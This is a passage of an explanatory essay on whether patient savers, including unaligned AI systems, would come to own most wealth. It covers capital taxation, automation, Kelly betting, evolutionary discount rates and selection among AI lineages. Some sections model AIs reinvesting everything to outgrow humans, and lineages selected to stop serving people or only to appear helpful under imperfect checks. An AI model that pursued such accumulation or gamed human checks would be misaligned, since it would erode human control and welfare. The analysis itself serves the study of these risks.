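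A progressive tax on capital income could keep wealth divided among several households indefinitely. If capital returns 5% before tax, a 60% tax leaves a rich household with 2%, and a 20% tax leaves a poorer one with 4%. If those happen to be their discount rates, and the economy is not growing, neither household's share of wealth grows. Trammell and Patel point out that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, still lets capital concentrate completely in the long run. To prevent that, the taxes a person can expect to pay in future must be a larger fraction of their wealth the richer they are.

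Population growth can also keep the most patient agents from owning everything. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy in which new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing households make no provision for them. Newcomers need capital to work with but bring none, so capital stays scarcer and its return stays above the most patient agents' discount rate. If the return is high enough, less patient people also find it worth saving and own some of the capital. Otherwise, the most patient agents still own everything. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from concentrated to shared ownership.

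Ramsey himself described another exception. If people don't care about their heirs, each person starts with nothing, saves while young and spends those savings before dying. At any moment many people are middle-aged and have savings, so even fairly impatient people can together own a good deal of capital. But these savers, like Bouché and Pakhnin's newcomers, build up their capital from wages. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working in a fully automated economy, where the young would have almost nothing to save unless their parents gave them wealth much earlier.

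### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel published their essay in December 2025 in response to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise for generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about the future, because the relation between capital and labour will change.

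They argue that capital and labour have been complements until now, so wages could protect people who save little. A worker with two hands gets much less use from a third hammer than from the first two, so when the rich build more hammers, workers' time becomes more valuable. Total capital income can even fall, just as well-owners in a desert would earn less in total if they dug so many wells that water became almost free. Accumulating capital therefore raised wages and limited the income gap between owners and workers.

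Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly how strongly firms shift from labour to capital when labour becomes relatively more expensive. Suppose capital earns 40% of all income and capital per worker then doubles. Capital's share falls to 25% if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises to about 49% if it is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour limits production.

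Full automation, as they define it, means machines are plentiful and can make every good or service, or a close substitute. Like Growiec and colleagues, they expect nearly all income to go to capital owners from then on. Incomes would be extremely unequal even if everybody saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. People who persistently saved more would pull further and further ahead, because neither falling returns nor rising wages would narrow the gap.

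The complementarity of capital and labour has restrained the concentration of income more than the concentration of ownership. Capital and labour are complements in Mitra and Sorger's model too, and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. Complementarity there limits how much capital that household wants and gives everybody else a wage. Automation would remove both the limit and the wage. A patient owner could go on multiplying its capital without driving down the return, and people who had spent theirs would have only gifts or public payments to live on. Trammell and Patel write that a family that splurged its fortune could essentially never recover.

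They also expect many people to enter such an economy with the wrong kind of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses aren't used to make robots or computers. These people would start with less wealth and a lower return on it.

### Objections to Trammell and Patel

Some critics doubt that machines will replace all human work, since people may always prefer human athletes, artists or carers. Trammell and Patel reply that their argument doesn't require every job to be automated. It requires only that machine-made alternatives exist and that people find them tolerable enough not to spend a growing share of their income on the human versions. Nobody can yet know whether people's tastes will allow this. If people reject the substitutes, wages could make up a larger share of income than they do today.

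In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may well raise the share of income going to capital, but denies that the share must reach 100%. It would do so only if machines replaced people perfectly at every task, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour. Capital grows without limit only if its return always covers depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, each additional machine must yield more than 33% a year for capital to keep growing, however many machines there already are. If the yield ever falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

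Albrecht argues that the progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines nearly worthless. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, much of it because next year's chips are better. However, the same progress lets each dollar saved buy more computing power than the year before, which raises the yield on new machines. Obsolescence therefore makes unlimited growth harder than the slogan "robots building robots" suggests, but does not rule it out. Shortages of land and energy are a more lasting obstacle. Trammell and Patel think natural resources, which now earn about 5% of all income, could remain a minor cost for a long time, but they make no claim about how long growth would last.

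They argue that labour could not keep a fixed share of income for ever. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps its share, wages rise without limit, so any machine that can do a person's job, however expensive, eventually becomes cheaper than the person. This is a strong argument against a stable labour share in a growing economy, but a weaker one in the case Albrecht has in mind, where accumulation has stopped and wages may have stopped rising too.

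Albrecht's less extreme outcome is less reassuring about the human share of wealth than it seems, because he assumes that all savers demand about the same return, around 3% to 5% after depreciation. If AIs were content with 1%, they would keep building machines after people had stopped, and the return would settle near 1%. People would then be in the situation Mitra and Sorger describe, with decent wages and a shrinking share of the capital. Albrecht's argument gives us reason to expect that people would still earn an income from work, which matters a great deal to how they live, but not that they would keep their share of wealth.

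Albrecht also objects that workers would end up paying for the global, progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. A 50% tax then raises the pre-tax return to 8%, because people build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much. With fewer machines to work with, workers earn less. The more easily machines can replace people, the more the stock of machines shrinks. Making the tax worldwide would not prevent this, because savers who can't escape it by moving their wealth abroad can still consume that wealth.

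Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today, but think it worth doing to limit inequality. The two sides are partly talking about different periods. While most people still live on wages, Albrecht's warning applies in full. Once wages are a negligible part of income, a tax that lowers them does little harm, and people gain the money the government pays them from the revenue. A capital tax introduced decades before full automation could therefore hurt the people it was meant to help.

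One commenter under the essay objected that economists treat preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them and AI may soon shape culture. Both ρ and γ would then change over time. If companies used AI to persuade people to spend more now, people's discount rates would in effect rise and they would lose their share of wealth faster. An AI that encouraged its users to save would have the opposite effect.

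## Does patience still win when investments are risky?

Patience still helps when investments are risky, but investors can lose share of wealth by risking too much or too little, or by forecasting badly, however much they save. In most of the models of patience, everybody earns the same certain return. When returns are uncertain, the investor who earns the most on average can also be the most likely to go broke.

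### The stake with the best average

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it came up heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any part of their money on each flip, and a winning bet earned as much as the stake.

A player who bets everything on heads gains 20% per flip on average, more than any smaller bet would gain, but loses everything on the first tail. After ten flips, about one such player in 165 would have $25,600 and the rest would have nothing, for an average of $155. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly (1956) pointed out that a gambler who always bets everything maximises expected wealth but is certain to go broke if the game never ends.

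Suppose instead that the player stakes a fraction f of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many flips about 60% are wins, so the long-run growth rate per flip is:

growth = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so good and bad luck average out over time. Raising the stake f increases growth through the wins at the rate 0.6/(1 + f) and reduces it through the losses at the rate 0.4/(1 − f). These rates are equal when f is 20%, so that is the best stake. For any even-money bet with a winning probability p above one half, the same calculation gives f = 2p − 1, which is the Kelly rule for such a bet.

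The table shows what would happen to $25 over 300 flips with no limit on winnings. The typical result is the median, which half of players would beat.

| Stake on each flip | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,500 | $2,300 |
| 20% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | $270 billion | $12 |
| 50% | $65 trillion | a tenth of a cent |
| 100% | $14 trillion trillion | nothing |

Half the Kelly stake still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate, while twice the Kelly stake gives no growth. Someone unsure of the odds should therefore err toward staking too little.

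Haghani and Dewey's players were mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, but few played well. The experimenters capped winnings at $250 and calculated that a player who steadily bet 10% to 20% of their money on each flip would have a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point.

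Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He didn't think this meant everyone should use it. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. An agent with a curvature (γ) of 1 chooses the Kelly stake, one with a higher γ stakes less, and one with a lower γ stakes more. The paperclip-making AI with a γ of zero would stake everything on every flip.

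### Who survives in a market

In a market, investors' own trades set the odds. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys what economists have proved about which investors survive in markets. In its simplest example, one of two events happens each period, and investors buy claims that pay out only if a particular event occurs.

Suppose the two events are rain and drought, and rain has a 60% chance each year. One investor puts 60% of her savings on rain and 40% on drought, while another splits his evenly. Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel when we compare their wealth. Rain raises her wealth relative to his by 20%, and drought lowers it by 20%. These are the same gains and losses as in the coin game at the Kelly stake, so she typically gains 2% a year on him. Here the Kelly rule is to divide savings in proportion to the true probabilities, which gives the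 fastest long-run growth.

Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one trader's way of saving and investing gives their wealth share the highest expected growth rate, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Among people who save equally, the winner is the investor closest to the Kelly rule. The proof assumes that traders can buy a claim on every possible event and that their saving and investing habits are fixed. The winner doesn't have to be rational. A rational investor who dislikes risk more than the Kelly rule allows can lose to someone who follows the rule out of habit.

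Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé studied a market in which traders divide their wealth among dividend-paying assets in fixed proportions. They found that only one rule, an analogue of Kelly's, keeps a positive share of the market from any starting point. According to the essay *Dreamtime Finance*, if prices depart from what this rule implies, some strategy can gain share, however small its initial share. An AI with 1% of all wealth could therefore profit when humans misprice assets.

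Trammell and Patel apply such results to an automated economy. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and some people roughly follow the Kelly criterion. Then, for any share below 100%, the probability that these people own at least that share of the world approaches 1 over time. This result does not cover the case where one group invests better and the other saves more.

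Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, answered this for traders who choose how much to save. They found that a trader survives only if no other trader has a lower sum of discount rate (ρ) and forecasting error. The error is the long-run growth a Kelly investor would give up by betting on the trader's beliefs instead of the true probabilities, so it is 2% a year for the man who thinks rain and drought are equally likely. The result assumes that traders live forever, they can bet on every possible event, total income stays within fixed limits, and everybody maximises ordinary discounted utility. If the economy keeps growing, the sum to compare is ρ + γg plus the forecasting error.

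In ordinary preferences, γ governs both risk-taking and saving, so taste for risk has no separate effect here. In the earlier example, a human with a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1.5 tied with an AI with a ρ of 3% and a γ of 0.5 when capital had a guaranteed return of 4%. Suppose instead that safe assets return 2% and shares return 6% on average, with a volatility of 20% a year. Volatility lowers long-run growth by half its square, or two percentage points, so a Kelly investor, who would hold only shares in this case, would see their wealth grow at 4%.

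The AI borrows to hold twice its wealth in shares. This adds eight percentage points to its average return, but volatility lowers its growth by the same amount, so its wealth grows by 2% a year even though it spends nothing. The human holds two-thirds of their wealth in shares, earns about 3.8% after accounting for volatility and spends 1.8%, so their wealth also grows by 2%. They tie again because the AI's overbetting cancels out its advantage from not spending.

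The AI in this example has no spending left to cut, so taking still more risk would reduce its share of total wealth. If it held stocks worth three times its wealth, its wealth would shrink by 4% a year.

### How investors with wrong beliefs survive

People who forecast accurately can lose wealth share to people who don't if they can't bet against each other's mistakes. Blume and Easley describe an economy with a single asset that doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, and an equally patient optimist thinks it will triple. Because both have a γ of 0.5, a higher expected return makes them save more, so the optimist saves 37.5% of his wealth each period and the accurate trader saves 25%. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods. An AI that overestimated future returns could outgrow better-informed people in the same way.

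Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, showed that investors with wrong beliefs can survive even if they can bet on everything. His model separates investors' dislike of risk from their reluctance to postpone consumption. When an investor has become a tiny part of the market, other people's beliefs set the prices, so some assets look like bargains to that investor. If high expected returns make the investor save more, the extra saving can make up for the bad bets and "outsave" extinction, as Borovička put it in a 2013 draft. Optimists have a further advantage because they hold more of the risky assets that earn higher returns.

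QuantEcon's online lecture on this model, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, considers an optimist who overestimates annual growth by half a percentage point and competes with an accurate investor. If both postpone consumption readily when returns rise (an elasticity of 1.5), the optimist survives when risk aversion is above about 1.5, on a scale where a Kelly investor has 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, risk aversion must be above about 9.6. If risk aversion is low enough, which investor takes over depends on luck. The model's two types of investor have identical preferences and never learn from experience. It shows that people could keep some share of wealth despite poor forecasts, but not that they could do so against an AI with different preferences.

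A steady supply of new investors can also prevent the best forecasters from coming to dominate the market. In the model from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), investors who grew rich from correct forecasts in the past set today's prices, while those whose forecasts are correct today will only become rich later.

### When skill outweighs thrift

Suppose that humans spend 2% of their wealth each year, the AI spends nothing, and both bet in proportion to their beliefs. Each year they trade on 100 independent events, one after another, each with a true probability of 51%. Humans know this, but the AI thinks the probability is 50%. Each event typically raises the ratio of human to AI wealth by 0.02%, so 100 of them raise it by 2% a year, which offsets the spending and keeps the ratio at 99 to 1.

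The gain grows with the square of the edge, so with an edge of two percentage points, just 25 events a year would be enough. If the AI had the one-point edge instead, the odds would fall by 4% a year, and parity would come after 115 years rather than 230.

Luck can hide such differences for a long time. In this example, ordinary luck over a century could easily leave the odds seven times higher or lower than expected. QuantEcon compares an investor who overestimates each year's growth by a tenth of its standard deviation with a rival who has correct beliefs and starts with equal weight in the economy. After 200 years, the rival has only a 76% chance of being ahead.

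Early tests gave little sign that AI models had an edge over markets. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had leading models of early 2026 bet throughout a simulated season of English Premier League football. Every model lost money on average, with the best losing 8%, and only three of 25 runs made a profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder, and newer models may do better.

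Overconfidence makes the Kelly rule dangerous. Someone who mistakes the 60% coin for a 70% coin will stake 40% of their money on each flip, which gives no growth. In experiments reported in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), many AI models that followed the Kelly formula lost everything, because the formula treated each disagreement with the market as a real edge. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only part of the Kelly amount for this reason.

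People could also lose share by being too cautious, though they can't all hold only safe assets. While humans own 99% of everything, they must own nearly all of the risky assets, so the prices of those assets fall until people are willing to hold them. If γ is 2 and volatility is 15%, roughly that of American shares over the past 50 years, people demand an extra return of 4.5 percentage points a year. A small Kelly investor would borrow to hold twice its wealth in shares, and its wealth would grow about 1.1 points a year faster than theirs. An AI that did this would take about 400 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half, even if it spent the same share of its wealth as people did.

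Trammell and Patel advise people who start far behind to take unusually large risks, because they have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably go bust. An AI in a hurry might gamble for the same reason, but a patient one has no need to. An AI that had 1% of all wealth and made only fair bets would have a 2% chance of reaching half before losing everything.

Blume and Easley argue that in any finite group of irrational traders, even the lucky ones eventually lose. Similarly, having many reckless AIs would not ensure that some stay lucky. If 1,000 players each repeatedly bet everything, double or nothing, on their own coin with a 60% chance of winning, about six would have money left after ten flips, and probably none after twenty. But AIs with a common goal could pool their money after every flip, and would then gain close to 20% each time with little risk. Pooling protects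 only against independent risks, so it would not help in a crash that hit every investment at once.

### If both sides have equally good advisers

Like Astral Codex Ten, Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to be equally good for everybody, or at least for everybody with the same budget. Trammell and Patel think some investors may have useful private knowledge at first, but expect its value to fade. If people and unaligned AIs act on the same forecasts, neither side gains from the other's errors. Borovička's mechanism for survival would also fail, because it depends on disagreement.

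Their returns could still differ. Advisers with identical forecasts would recommend less risk to a cautious client than to a bold one. Trammell and Patel also note that if good advice costs proportionally less for a large fortune, the rich will earn more. Humans would start with 99% of the wealth, but it would be spread among billions of people, mostly in small amounts, while a few AIs might hold the other 1%.

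If people and AIs chose the same risks and had access to the same investments, they would hold the same portfolio. A crash would then cut both fortunes by the same fraction and leave the ratio between them unchanged, so only the difference in spending would shift their shares of wealth.

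## Does selection favour the patient or those with the most offspring?

Selection by birth rate leads to a population mostly from large families, while selection by saving leaves most of the wealth with patient owners. Among people the two often conflict, because a couple with eight children has more heirs than a couple with one but usually no more capital to leave them. But an AI that buys a computer to run another copy of itself saves and reproduces in the same step. Whether selection would favour AIs that serve people depends largely on whether people can reward the ones that do.

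### Selection among agents that plan

The models so far took each agent's preferences as given. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, asked which preferences would become common if selection went on for a very long time. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote, disagreeing with the many people who expect it to favour selfishness. He argued that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need resources first, so both will try to survive, accumulate and defend what they have. How fast they expand doesn't depend on their final goals, but it does depend on whether they care about the distant future, because anyone who doesn't has little reason to invest in it.

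He expected this to happen in several ways. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and may use their political power to shape the next century's government rather than to win today's disputes. On this view, in a thousand years people's preferences about their own lives will have almost no influence compared with preferences about the very long run.

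Christiano gave two reasons why history doesn't look like this. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so they evolved drives that lead to offspring without planning. People also pass on their values imperfectly. Children form their own, and a foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that could set their successors' values directly would remove both obstacles.

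Christiano thought this was good news, because people's stated long-term wishes seemed mostly altruistic to him. But the argument applies equally to an AI that wants paperclips in a million years, and that AI has no present comforts to pay for. Christiano conceded in the comments that values could change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this well at between 50% and 90%. A commenter doubted that planners with stable values would survive, because the kind people could build in time might be too inefficient to compete with cruder designs.

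The main published challenge is Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), which uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In this equation, a group's share of the population grows at its own rate of spread minus the population's average rate. Suppose that people who care about the future and have roughly Christiano's values begin as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, against 1 for everyone else. They make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten. Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible. If they begin at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, the first group peaks at just over 20% and then shrinks. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and argues that nobody has a principled way to estimate the real ones. An unaligned AI that reinvested everything could take the place of the fanatics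 in this model.

Crawford also denies that people who care about the future will necessarily do more to shape it. They are more aware that a drastic step could turn out very badly and that they know little about which values they would hold on reflection, so they may hold back where a short-sighted politician would not. This is a good objection where influence comes from seizing power or making irreversible choices. It is weaker against saving, because someone who doesn't yet know what to do with the future can invest now and decide later.

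In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why billions of years of selection haven't produced more patience, if selection rewards it. Returns on investment have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so a nation, religion or family with a long view could have bought future influence cheaply, yet hardly any seem to have done so. He considers three explanations. Genes may still control how much people discount the future. People may be so bad at long-term plans that successful groups learned to put their resources into children, converts and war, which managers find harder to steal or waste than a fund. He leans towards the third explanation, that cultures have not yet found a reliable way to plan far ahead. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he expects competition to eventually produce organisations that can do this, and expects those organisations to dominate.

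High returns are weaker evidence of impatience than this suggests. By the ρ + γg test, people with no impatience (ρ = 0) and a curvature (γ) of 2 need a 4% return to keep pace with an economy that grows by 2%. They save little because they expect to be richer later. But the opportunity Hanson describes is real for an agent with a lower γ.

### What discount rate would evolution produce?

Biologists and economists have tried to estimate how much natural selection would make people discount the future. In most of their models, the value of a benefit is how much it adds to a person's share of the future gene pool.

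Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied a population that grows to the limit its environment can support. The people who survive selection act as if they cared about every later generation as much as their own. They follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest consumption per person that can last indefinitely. Their discount rate then equals long-run population growth, as Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*. When a population grows by 1% a year, a child born next year is a 1% smaller part of it than a child born now. Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to put the rate somewhere between zero and a few percent a year. Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

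Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, started from the fact that a child carries only half of each parent's genes. A mother who gives up a benefit so that her daughter can enjoy one at the same age, a generation later, breaks even genetically only if the daughter's benefit is twice as large. His formula is:

discount rate = ln(1 ÷ relatedness) ÷ generation length + population growth

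With a relatedness of one half, a generation of 28.9 years and no population growth, the discount rate is 2.4% a year. Rogers took this as a prediction of the long-term interest rate and found it close to the observed rate. He also predicted that young adults would be the least patient. By his calculation, a 20-year-old woman should treat a benefit that arrives when she is 40 as worth about half its face value, and should discount the first five years of the wait at nearly 6% a year.

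Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, showed that the 2% prediction holds only if parents already make transfers of this kind and could make them slightly larger or smaller, which need not be the case. The pattern by age has held up somewhat better. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, also found that selection may well make the young "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

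A third approach adds the risk of death. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that if each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate equal to population growth plus the death rate. The rate is higher if disasters strike everybody together. Suppose births would double a population every year and each person has an even chance of dying. With independent deaths, the population stays level. If a single disaster kills either everyone or no one, anyone alive next year lives in a population twice as large, so a child born then adds half as much to their share of it. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, points out that droughts, crop failures and changes in climate exposed our ancestors to much shared risk. This may explain why people are more impatient than the slow population growth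 of prehistory would suggest.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that patience could have evolved even though hunter-gatherers could hardly save or borrow, because they made large transfers between generations, such as food for children.

In all three models, people discount the future for biological reasons that an AI might not share. If an AI passed its goals to its copies exactly, its relatedness to them would be 1, and the first term in Rogers's formula would be zero. Backups could make its death rate very low, leaving only population growth as a reason to discount. An AI in a population of AIs growing by 20% a year would then want a return of about 20%, which is the return it needs to keep its share. But this describes what selection would favour after many rounds of copying, and the first AIs will have whatever patience their training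 gives them.

### Large families as a form of investment

People can also gain future influence by giving up some consumption now to have children. In a group that grows this way, births are like investment income, and members who leave are like spending.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, are a well-documented case. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 411,000 of them in 2025, up from about 178,000 in 2000, a growth rate of roughly 3.4% a year. Amish couples typically have six or seven children, and about 85% of those children join the church as adults. The Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, made up about 14% of Israel's population in 2024 and were growing by about 4% a year, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Haredi women have more than six children on average. Most estimates suggest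 that between 10% and 20% of people raised Haredi later leave.

The Hutterites show how such growth can slow. About 400 of these communal farmers settled in colonies on the North American plains in the 1870s. By 1950 there were about 8,500, an increase of more than 4% a year for seven decades. Married women had around ten children each, and very few people left. By the 1990s women were having roughly half as many children, and more young people were leaving. The population has grown by about 2.5% a year since 1950, to about 50,000 today.

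A group that makes up 0.1% of a population of constant size must grow 500-fold to become half of it. At 3% growth a year, this takes 210 years, slightly less time than an AI with 1% of all wealth needs to catch up with people who spend 2% of theirs each year. The Amish are already slightly more than 0.1% of Americans.

The result depends heavily on how many children stay. The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years, that all children survive and that nobody joins from outside.

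| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per year | Years from 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 3.2% | 199 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.0% | 317 |
| 4 | 85% | 1.8% | 351 |
| 4 | 50% | none | never |

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann expected strictly religious groups to become a larger share of the population throughout the world, because they have many children, most of whom stay in the group, and live among secular people who have few. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), by the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page, generalises the argument. United Nations forecasts assume that birth rates in rich countries will settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page assumed instead that children partly inherit a tendency to have large or small families.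 Each generation then contains more people from large families than the last, so birth rates rise again and world population exceeds the UN forecasts. This mechanism also works on differences between ordinary families, so it doesn't require a closed community.

Samuel Arenberg and co-authors replied in 2022, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, that even if families pass on high fertility, the population grows in the long run only if high-fertility parents have enough children who go on to have large families themselves. Suppose women in one group have three children each, 60% of whom stay in the group, while other women have 1.5. The group then replaces only 90% of itself each generation. Its share of the population still rises because other women have fewer children, but only to 20%, since the children who leave join the majority.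 The whole population then shrinks by a tenth per generation.

The two arguments are compatible. Selection can raise the share of people with a high-fertility background without making the population grow. Groups like the Amish easily pass Arenberg's test today, but the Hutterites' experience is a reason not to assume that such groups will keep growing at their current rate for two centuries. A group that makes up a tenth of a country's population also has to find land and work for its members, and cannot live apart as easily as a group of a few thousand.

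Departures and changing norms also limit how well people can transmit thrift, so inheritance distinguishes children from savings more sharply than they do. If a couple with $1,000,000 has one child, the child inherits $1,000,000, and if they have five, each inherits $200,000. The family's total wealth is no larger with five children, and may be smaller because raising children costs money. If a family's wealth and numbers both grow by 3% a year, its wealth per member stays the same.

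Large families have nevertheless been able to gain wealth share in the past, because each child could work and bring in wages. Parents with many children can, however, spend less on educating each one. Trammell and Patel point out that full automation would remove the income from wages. They conclude, against Kaufmann, that savers would end up with the wealth in an automated world, however few children they had.

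They make an exception for the case where governments permanently cap inequality, for instance by limiting the highest income to some multiple of the median. A group's share of wealth would then depend on its share of the population again. Having more children would raise a group's share of wealth even more directly than it does today, because an extra child would no longer leave its siblings poorer. If everybody received an equal share of all capital at birth, a group that grew from 0.1% to half of the population would also go from owning 0.1% of the wealth to owning half, without saving anything. Equal shares per person would protect humans as a whole from AI only if the law did not count AI copies as people, since AIs can multiply much faster than humans.

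### When copying is reinvestment

Unlike a human child, who needs capital to live on, an AI copy consists partly of capital, because it exists only while a computer runs it. To make more copies, an AI has to buy or rent more hardware. Each copy comes with the machine it runs on and can start earning at once, so the AI doesn't divide an inheritance among its descendants.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models selection under these conditions. In the model, competing lineages are families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, and a lineage's size is the computing power it runs on. Each unit of computing power earns resources that can pay for more units. In each training and deployment cycle, which takes three months to a year, a unit either puts all its earnings into new units or spends a fraction k of them on a service to humans, such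 as public health work.

If the service costs 5% of earnings and brings nothing in return, a lineage that always helps shrinks by 5% per cycle relative to one that never does. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, its relative size falls to 8% of its starting value. This is the basic equation for wealth share, with help for humans in place of consumption. Lineages that reinvest more become more common even if no AI is patient or wants wealth.

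Helpful AIs may make people richer and so better able to support AI, but this gives the helpful lineage no advantage over its rivals, which benefit just as much. It needs a benefit that they don't get, and Lo and Zhao suggest that this could be repair after a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in its shared weights or a loss of power. Humans might then restore the units that had helped them but not the others.

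In the simplest case, a failure happens in a fraction p of cycles, humans restore only units that helped, and the lineage can't repair itself. If a fraction f of its units help, only those survive a failure, while in normal cycles the cost of helping reduces growth. Apart from constants, the lineage's long-run growth per cycle is:

p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − k × f)

This is highest when f equals p/k or, if p is larger than k, when every unit helps. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of earnings, selection favours lineages in which a fifth of the units help. Helping people is a form of insurance here, and such a lineage spends 2% of its earnings on it, the same as the probability of a failure. The Kelly investor who divided her savings between rain and drought followed the same rule.

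Humans can get more help if they also reward helpful units in normal cycles. Once a unit can expect to gain more resources by helping than it uses to help, selection favours lineages in which every unit helps.

Without such rewards, the arrangement is fragile. In the example with a 2% risk and a 10% cost, selection favours no help at all if humans judge which units deserve repair with less than about 86% accuracy. Even with perfect judgment, help disappears once the lineage's ability to repair itself reaches about a fifth of what humans can do for it. Lo and Zhao show several ways in which this could come about:

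- If a lineage can buy more protection by investing in its own repair than by serving people, selection favours lineages that stop serving them altogether.
- If humans can repair only a limited amount, a growing AI population leaves less repair for each unit.
- If everybody benefits from helpful AI, people who don't bother to check which systems deserve repair do better than people who do.

Penalties are no simple substitute, since harsh ones combined with imperfect tests can favour AIs that only appear to help.

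Lo and Zhao also ask whether humans survive. They assume that self-directed AI activity lowers human population growth, and that it does more harm as AIs become more numerous. In one set of 1,000 simulations, which differed only in when failures happened, the human population ended up on the path to lasting growth in 52%. Those results concern the number of people, not their property, and they depend on the assumed harm, whereas the result about which lineages grow fastest does not.

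The model leaves out the firms and customers who now decide which AI systems to copy and mostly choose ones that are useful to them. Their choices work like the reward in normal cycles, so for now selection probably favours service of some kind. This would no longer hold for AIs that could pay for their own hardware and no longer needed customers, or that earned their income mainly from other AIs.

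The size of the gift also matters. A lineage that gave people 0.1% of its earnings, with nothing in return, would lose only about 5% of its relative size in 50 cycles and would still have more than a third of its original relative size after 1,000. In a rich enough economy, 0.1% could support everybody in comfort. Selection could take only a few decades to remove an AI that spent a tenth of its earnings on people, but it would take centuries to remove one that cared about them slightly.

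## Do patient savers and rich families pull ahead in practice?

Patient people tend to be richer than impatient ones, and rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns than others. Yet few families have kept increasing their share of wealth for more than a few generations, because families spend their fortunes, divide them among heirs, pay tax on them, invest them badly and give them away. Several of these losses happen only because owners have human wants and eventually die, so the record of family fortunes is a poor guide to how an AI owner would do.

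### Patience and wealth

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues paid Danes to make choices about money and then looked up how rich they were. They invited 27,613 people in their thirties and early forties who had lived in Copenhagen as children, and 3,620 completed the experiment online. In each choice, participants had ten blocks of points worth about $4 each. They could take each block after eight weeks, or wait another eight weeks for one worth 5% to 25% more.

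The researchers linked these choices to official records of wealth. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third consistently ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher among people their age than the least patient third. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education did, and half as well as parental wealth did. About three-quarters of the link remained after the researchers controlled for 70 other factors, including income, schooling and inheritance. This suggests that patient people are probably richer partly because they save more.

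People might also become patient because being rich makes it easier to wait. To check this, Epper and colleagues used a survey of 2,548 older Danes who had answered a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Those who were patient then were also richer about three decades later.

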